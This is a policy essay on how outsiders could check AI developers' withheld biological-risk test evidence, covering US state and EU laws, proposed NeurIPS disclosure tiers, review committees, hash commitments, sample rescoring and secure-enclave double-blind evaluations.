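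An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. Reviewers would then have less reason to fear losing any one client. But if companies could still choose their own reviewers, a reviewer who criticized a company might get no further work, even with the fund paying. So the fund would also need to assign reviewers to companies, and its managers would need to be independent of the Forum's members.

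### Time, publication and expertise

SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, which was enough to run benchmarks many times but not to recruit novices and measure uplift. Anthropic's 30 days for reviewing a report would be too short for a replication, but a reviewer who received the records could complete the other three checks in that time. For example, if a virologist needed three hours to grade each of the 28 protocols from the April 2026 trial, rescoring all of them would take 84 hours, or about two working weeks.

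A reviewer may also be unable to publish its disagreements. METR did publish criticism of the February Risk Report. For its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, however, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. A reader of an approved report cannot tell whether the company removed a criticism or the reviewer had none. SecureBio's current work for Anthropic has the same weakness, which is in tension with SecureBio's commitment to control what its public reports say. But because the review is publicly known, people would at least notice if it never appeared.

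Finally, there may be too few qualified evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the same arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had asked for. Krell's objection is strong against any claim that METR has checked the whole company, but weaker against a narrow biological review, because a few virologists could read one rubric closely.

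Anthropic's criteria may make those virologists harder to find. Anthropic wants reviewers with significant experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead, and few laboratory scientists have that experience. But one reviewer does not need all the skills. SecureBio found 68 virologists to write questions for its virology test. People like them could judge whether a gate describes a fatal mistake, while a testing specialist checks the elicitation and the statistics.

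## Laws on redaction and audit

Outside evaluators have seen unredacted biological evidence only because developers chose to show it to them. A law could give evaluators a right to that access, but most of the laws that US states had passed by December 2026 do not. They let developers remove sensitive text from public documents, require them to explain the removal, and leave the full version with the company.

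### What California requires developers to publish

California adopted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law covers companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text.

When a company with annual revenue above $500 million releases such a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. Smaller developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and can leave out test results.

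Catastrophic risks include expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon, if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so the legal question includes whether a model helps more than ordinary resources would.

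The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Those laws could include weapons and export rules. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the removed information for five years.

### An imagined summary without its rubric

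Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue asks biologists to write laboratory protocols with its new model. The draft system card includes the average scores and a 20-item rubric. Before publication, the company deletes the rubric and adds a note: "Grading criteria removed for public safety, because they rank the steps of a dangerous procedure." The note probably satisfies SB 53, since it gives the type of material and the reason for removing it without revealing any step.

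If the company also deleted the internet-only group's average and cited trade secrets, the deletion would be much harder to defend as "necessary", because a rival could learn very little from one average. But SB 53 does not require anyone to approve redactions in advance, so the state's Attorney General would have to notice the problem and sue.

The company could also avoid having to explain anything by leaving the rubric out of the draft. A developer must explain its redactions and keep the redacted material, but the law requires only a summary, which can be complete without grading criteria. A developer that blacks out its rubric therefore takes on more obligations than one that never mentions it. The score range missing from Anthropic's Opus 4 card, which predates the law, was an unmarked omission of this kind.

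The five-year rule preserves less than a full check would need. It covers the deleted rubric but not the biologists' protocols, unless the company redacted those from the card too. An investigator in 2030 could carry out a validity review but might have no protocols to rescore. The company also does not have to prove that the stored rubric is the one its graders used, although a checksum in the system card would prove this.

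SB 53 gives no outsider a right to read the rubric, though the Attorney General could presumably seek it in an investigation or lawsuit. An employee responsible for managing these risks may take information to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger, and the company may not retaliate. An employee who knew that the rubric ignored the hardest steps could report it this way, but the report would be exempt from California's public records law.

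The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception would probably protect a company that sincerely relied on a poor rubric. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can bring a case. The list of punishable failures includes not publishing a compliant document but does not expressly include discarding the unredacted text.

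### New York's narrower final version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version went further than California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that version would have required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted summary of the audit. Both offices could then have compared the public and unredacted versions of a protocol and questioned the redactions.

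New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that developers must publish a transparency report for each new model and may redact it, for example to protect trade secrets. The act no longer includes the audit, and it appears to no longer give the state access to unredacted protocols. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

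The act does not apply to companies that only use or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A research group that runs an uplift study on someone else's model would presumably not have to explain what it withholds, so RAND could still publish a study without naming the chatbots it tested.

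### What the EU's AI Office receives

European regulators have much stronger powers. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety and security chapter lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks that every signatory must assess.

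Under that chapter, a signatory gives an unredacted model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain how the developer built and scored its tests, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where human baselines exist, how the scores compare with them. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples allow a limited check of the scoring. If the original graders had misjudged one answer in five, five random samples would include at least one misjudged answer about two-thirds of the time.

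The public gets far less. Signatories publish a summarized report only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. For the imagined company, members of the public in Europe might learn no more than those in California, but an official in Brussels could learn how the rubric worked and read some of the graded protocols.

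The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. Qualified evaluators are scarce in biology, so some developers may have good reason to say they found none.

Companies that did not sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts to test it, so it does not have to rely on the developer's account. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imagined company, 3% is $60 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026.

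Officials must keep trade secrets and security-sensitive information confidential, and the Act does not require the AI Office to publish its opinion of a model report. The Office could conclude that a biological rubric was inadequate and settle the matter privately with the developer, while outsiders continued to rely on the original finding.

### Illinois's annual audits from 2028

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only state of the three that requires independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies much of SB 53, including its redaction rules. From January 2028, it also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's main section.

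The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. It is debatable whether this right covers a rubric that never appeared in a published document. A developer could argue that the auditor only needs to confirm that the developer ran the tests it had promised. But the same section of the act bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and allows only necessary redactions, and an auditor can hardly judge whether a developer followed either rule for a biological test without reading the rubric.

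The act gives the auditor access to materials but does not mention running the model. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials at the developer's premises and may restrict notes and copies. A virologist could still assess 20 grading criteria in a day under those conditions, but regrading dozens of long protocols without taking notes would be much harder. The auditing firm must also have access to technical experts in frontier model safety, but the act does not require biologists. A firm could therefore qualify without anyone able to tell a fatal laboratory error from a trivial one.

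The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed. This is more than STREAM requires of an attestation, and readers could learn from it whether the auditor saw the rubric or just a policy document. However, DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer redacts the report before sending it to the state. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and the redacted version, and sends the same redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

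The agency and the Attorney General can ask for the report, but the act again allows redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests. Legislators therefore seem to have expected that the state might sometimes obtain one, perhaps through an investigation, although they gave it no direct right to one.

Only the Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit, publishes a non-compliant document or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

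### California's rules for auditors

California passed two more laws in September 2026 that regulate the people who check AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of the first, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing how to measure them. Their work is closer to a validity review than Illinois's compliance audit.

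SB 813 does not require developers to hire a designated organization, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. SB 813 also gives a designated organization no right to see a rubric or test a model, so its access depends on what the developer agrees to. Developers have some incentive to take part, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider an audit done to a standard identified under the law. The audit does not decide the case.

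Each organization must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. It may redact the report on the same grounds that SB 53 allows developers. The law does not require it to publish its findings about any particular model. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses in deciding when to suspend or end a designation. Cybersecurity is a sensible concern because an organization might store several companies' biological test materials.

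The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, registration would probably be required for a firm checking whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework, but not for a virologist rescoring a trial.

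AB 1405 bars an auditor from working for a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Illinois prohibits only a financial interest between the auditor and the company. The difference could matter for Accenture because it has a joint business group with Anthropic. Under AB 1405, a registered auditor gives its signed report to the company it audited, and the bill's digest mentions no duty to publish it. California can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

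### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on advanced AI. The accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. The reported terms do not specify whether the auditor may read biological rubrics or test models without their safeguards, or whether the public will see the results.

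State law could make some of these promises enforceable. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework. If a company promised in that framework that an outside biologist would review its weapons tests every year, skipping the review could cost it up to $1 million. The rule also gives lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague.

| Law or agreement | Who may see unredacted biological evidence | Reading or testing | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
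|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No outsider by right | Neither | Developer's summary, with redactions explained | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No independent auditor; no clear right for the state | Neither, apparently | Developer's transparency report, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office and experts the Commission appoints; outside evaluators to a varying extent | Both | Summarized model report, where necessary | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
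| Illinois SB 315 | Annual auditor, from 2028 | Reading, possibly without notes or copies | Summary and redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Designated organizations, if the developer agrees | By agreement | No duty to publish findings about a model | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors, if the developer agrees | By agreement | Registry information; no stated duty to publish audits | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
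| White House accord | External auditor, to an unspecified extent | Unspecified | Unspecified | None |

### No known demand for withheld evidence

By December 2026 no regulator appears to have publicly demanded biological test evidence that a developer had withheld. Regulators could have made confidential requests, particularly in the EU, where the Commission can ask for documents without announcing it. By then the Commission had been able to enforce its rules for only a few months, and the first Illinois audits were more than a year away.

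Federal law could still change what states can require. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have reasons to prefer one national rule to several state ones. MLex (2026) reported in September that federal legislation remained stalled and expected other states to follow California's new audit laws in 2027. Laws modeled on SB 813 would let developers choose whether anyone checks their biological tests, whereas the Illinois approach would at least allow an auditor to ask for the rubric.

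## Proposals for confidential review

Researchers have proposed several ways to check withheld evidence without waiting for a law. Some proposals would make outside review a condition of publishing a safety claim or of withholding a file. Others use cryptography to show that nobody has altered a rubric, or to test a model without exposing either the model or the questions.

### Disclosure tiers for NeurIPS papers

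NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference, and developers cite research published there in their system cards. In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that the conference stop accepting safety claims about frontier models on trust. Anyone submitting a paper would list each of these claims, state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and place the evidence in one of three tiers.

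| Tier | When it applies | Who sees the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not materially raise the risk | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is feasible | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
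| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | Nobody outside; the paper explains why | Background only |

These tiers, unlike the Frontier Model Forum's, also limit what researchers may conclude. If no outsider may review the evidence, researchers can mention the result in a paper but cannot use it to argue that a model is "below threshold", that its safeguards are adequate or that its release is justified. A paper whose main finding depends on such evidence would not qualify as an empirical safety paper.

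The requirement would cover any paper that reports a test of biological uplift, regardless of the result or how much computing power went into the model. Researchers therefore couldn't avoid it by testing a small but dangerous model or by not claiming to have found anything.

The panel would have five to seven members from universities, government AI institutes and established evaluators. They would read the files on a secure system run by an outside host and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. Members would have to step aside if they had written a paper with the submitting researchers in the past five years. The host would have to check for these conflicts because members would not see the researchers' names.

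Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the panel's work with an invented paper, which claims that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts. The panel finds the claim adequately supported but adds caveats. One caveat is that the AI system's grades differed from those of the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the threshold calculation did not account for this. At that rate, the grades would differ on about 190 prompts across the whole test, enough to reverse the verdict if the score was close to the threshold. Readers would learn of the problem without seeing any prompts, but they would also need to know how close the score was to judge whether the problem mattered.

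### The NeurIPS rule applied to a virus trial

Suppose Anthropic had submitted its April 2026 virus-protocol trial to NeurIPS. Anthropic could publish the group sizes and averages and show the 18 critical-failure gates only to the panel. If the reviewers found the gates sound, the paper could claim that the Mythos Preview group, which averaged 4.3 failures, had not reached Anthropic's danger threshold of fewer than 1.8. If Anthropic showed nobody the gates, it could still report the 4.3 but could not cite it as evidence that the model was safe to release. This restriction seems right, since the meaning of the 4.3 depends on the gates.

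The review would need virologists, but the academics eligible for the panel specialize in machine learning, AI safety or measurement, so the biological expertise would have to come mainly from the host. Vishwarupe and colleagues would send claims about biological uplift to a government institute equipped to assess them.

The rule also applies to findings of danger. If scores from a secret rubric suggested that a model greatly helped novices, the paper could not claim that the model had crossed a threshold. This is a drawback, since people may be slower to act on a true warning. But the rule limits only a paper's conclusions, so a company could still add safeguards based on weak evidence, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.

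### Objections to the NeurIPS proposal

The most obvious objection is that nobody should release dangerous test material. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the controlled tier does not require public release, and that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine sensitive material in confidence.

Another objection is that AI companies can publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies submit important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a standing that a corporate report lacks. This answer is less convincing for biology. Anthropic published the virus trial in a system card, which no conference reviews. A company could also submit a cautious paper and draw a stronger conclusion in a press release on the same day.

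Critics might also object that stricter rules would drive companies away. The reply is that companies already combine publication with redaction and confidential sharing, and that if a company cannot accept even confidential review, "that is information about the claim". This information is ambiguous, because the company might be hiding a weak test or might be bound by rules on classified material. But readers have no more reason to rely on the claim in the second case than in the first.

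Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that a test cannot establish how a model will behave in use. They want researchers to state the test conditions so that readers can see where the uncertainty comes from. They also accept that reviewers may leak material or be too close to the companies. To reduce these risks, they propose fixed terms, conflict-of-interest rules and logs of who opened each file. The logs can help trace a leak, but they cannot stop a reviewer from remembering what a file contained.

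The trial version of the scheme would handle at most five papers per conference cycle, with 40 to 60 hours of panel time for each. Each member would spend roughly 6 to 12 hours on each paper, which is enough for a validity review but not for rescoring a whole trial.

### Committees that approve each restriction

Under the NeurIPS proposal, outsiders judge a paper's redactions when it is submitted. Navaie (2026) proposes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a committee approve each decision to withhold material. The committee would include at least the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject.

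A company's own safety team could replace the outside expert when the necessary knowledge is proprietary. A named external reviewer would still be required if the study claimed to reduce catastrophic risk. For claims used to justify releasing a model, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve research on human subjects.

The committee would sign a form that covers five points:

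- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it could do
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk
- how much of the material the team will disclose, and to whom
- a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction

A missing answer would be grounds for refusing the restriction. Anthropic could plausibly complete this form for the gates in its virus trial, but not for the score range missing from the Opus 4 card, because nobody could misuse a score range. Navaie accepts commercial confidentiality as another reason to withhold material, but the form has no place for it, so a company might be tempted to present a trade secret as a biological danger.

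A public log would record what kind of material the team had withheld, how far it had restricted access, when the committee would reconsider and who had signed. The IBBIS scheme for Microsoft's protein data has no review date. Naming the signatories gives critics someone to question and the committee a reason to be careful, but it also identifies people who have read hazardous material.

Critics could appeal on the grounds that a restriction is too broad, that the committee is not independent enough, or that the restriction has outlasted its review date. A new committee, with at least half of its members new to the case, would then reconsider the decision. The appeal is a useful safeguard, but up to half of the people hearing it could be defending their own decision. Navaie also sets no voting rule. If a simple majority decides and the company's safety team holds the expert's seat, insiders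 would have two of the three votes. Requiring the outside reviewer's agreement would prevent insiders from approving restrictions by themselves.

### Committing to a rubric before the study

A committee can decide who may read a rubric, but a later reviewer also needs to know that the team hasn't changed it since the start. Navaie lists published hashes as one way to make the rules harder to game. A hash is the same kind of code as the checksum that Smith and Sandbrink suggested. With a modern formula such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

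A team could use hashes as follows:

1. It finishes the tasks, rubric and analysis plan and saves each as a separate file.
2. It adds a salt, a long random number, to each file and keeps the salts secret.
3. It computes a hash of each salted file.
4. Before the first participant starts, it publishes the hashes in a public registry that records the date and does not allow later changes.
5. It runs the study and keeps the original files and salts.
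6. It gives them to a vetted reviewer, who recomputes the hashes and compares them with the published ones.

The salt prevents outsiders from guessing the contents. Suppose one file contained only the name of the virus used in a task. Without a salt, anyone could hash the names of a few hundred viruses and see which one matched. The salt is a random number that they would also have to guess, which is impossible in practice if the number is long enough.

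Hashing each file separately is useful because the team may want to publish only some of them. An analysis plan is usually harmless, so the team could release it with its salt after the study, and anyone could confirm that it was the original. If the plan and the rubric shared one hash, anyone checking the plan would also need the rubric.

Matching hashes prove that the files have not changed but, like preregistration, do not show that the files were any good. They also do not prove that the graders followed the rubric. A dishonest team could register several rubrics and later produce only the one that gave the best result. The registry could prevent this by linking every hash to a named study and showing readers all the hashes.

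### Rescoring a random sample

A reviewer with the right rubric still needs to know whether the graders applied it correctly. Rescoring every transcript may take too long, but rescoring a random sample can reveal widespread mistakes.

If 10% of a large set of transcripts were misgraded, a reviewer who rescored 30 chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. The chance that all 30 had been graded correctly would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

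| Share misgraded | Chance of finding an error in 10 transcripts | In 30 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

A sample of 30 is large enough to detect careless grading but too small to detect rare mistakes reliably. If the reviewer finds no errors in 30, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. If the reviewer finds three, the best estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every error.

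The developer must not choose the sample. It could publish a hash of the numbered transcripts and their marks, and the reviewer could then draw numbers at random. The developer could not replace an embarrassing transcript afterwards without changing the hash.

In the virus trial, a reviewer could check a sample of individual grading decisions instead of whole protocols. Graders marked each of the Mythos Preview group's 12 protocols on 18 gates, making 216 decisions. Suppose 10% of them were wrong, and every mistake was a failure recorded where there was none. The average number of failures per protocol would then be 1.8 too high. The corrected average of 2.5 would still be above Anthropic's threshold, so the conclusion would still hold. If the grading were this bad, a reviewer who checked 30 decisions would very probably find at least one mistake. This reviewer would have much less to mark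 than someone regrading all 12 protocols, but might still need to read long passages to judge one gate.

### Tests that hide the model and the questions

Replication requires having the model and the questions in the same place, but their owners may not trust each other with them. If an evaluator sends private questions to a developer's servers, the developer could see them and train on them. If the developer sends the model to the evaluator, someone might steal it.

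Independent runs are worth doing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

A secure enclave can keep both sides' material private. It is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company running the computer cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one:

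1. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
2. The chip produces a signed hash of the software running inside. Each side checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both through encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may hide part of its own, provided that software confirms the hidden part uses only approved operations that cannot send data out.
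5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.
6. The enclave shuts down and erases its temporary encryption key.

Engineers call the signed hash an attestation, but it verifies only the software and hardware and is not a reviewer's statement about the quality of the evidence. The protection also depends on the chip maker and the cloud company not working together to break it, and on the approved software having no serious flaws.

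### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

The nonprofit OpenMined, which develops the software that coordinates these steps, ran an early pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the partners used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of UK AISI's confidential questions.

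With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The two organizations spent the rest reaching agreement, even though nothing involved was secret. A real biological test would presumably take longer to approve.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a more demanding pilot, in which both the model and the questions were private. The nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI used prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons that no model had processed before, including some on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. The Singapore institute's prompts dealt with harmful content in a local context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation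 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the evaluators could not see the model's internal parameters and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

The pilot shows that the procedure works with real secrets, but it provides no evidence about biological risk, because Trask and colleagues published no scores. They acknowledge several security gaps. The team could not rebuild the model's software entirely from open-source parts, so some of the code was never open to inspection, a limitation AVERI accepted. Outsiders could not independently reproduce the exact operating system that ran in the enclave. Google's own services signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running.

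Google's role is the most serious of these limits. AVERI wanted to keep its prompts from Google, yet Google supplied the cloud computer and checked its security. Using another company's cloud, or a verification service run by someone else, would reduce how much the evaluator has to trust the developer.

Scale is another obstacle, because the pilot used a computer with a single graphics chip and the largest models need many working together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in their account of the 2024 pilot that the timing of messages between chips might leak information about a model. Legal agreements and code review also still took longer than the computing in 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to run evaluations with OpenMined's software and use the results to develop voluntary standards.

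In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect double-blind evaluation to be particularly important for highly sensitive tests, such as those that government bodies run. SecureBio could use it to run its virology questions on a new model without letting the developer record them. The same software could let a statistician run approved code on a trial's individual scores without seeing the scores. But a validity review still requires someone to read the rubric, and open-ended answers often need human graders. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and assessed the answers themselves.

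Keeping the questions secret from the developer also creates a risk. If the model has no safeguards, an evaluator could ask it for dangerous help and the developer would have no record of the request. The developer would need to vet the evaluator before the test, or have an independent biosecurity specialist approve the questions. The same specialist could settle a dispute over a surprising score, since the developer could not check the questions for faults itself.
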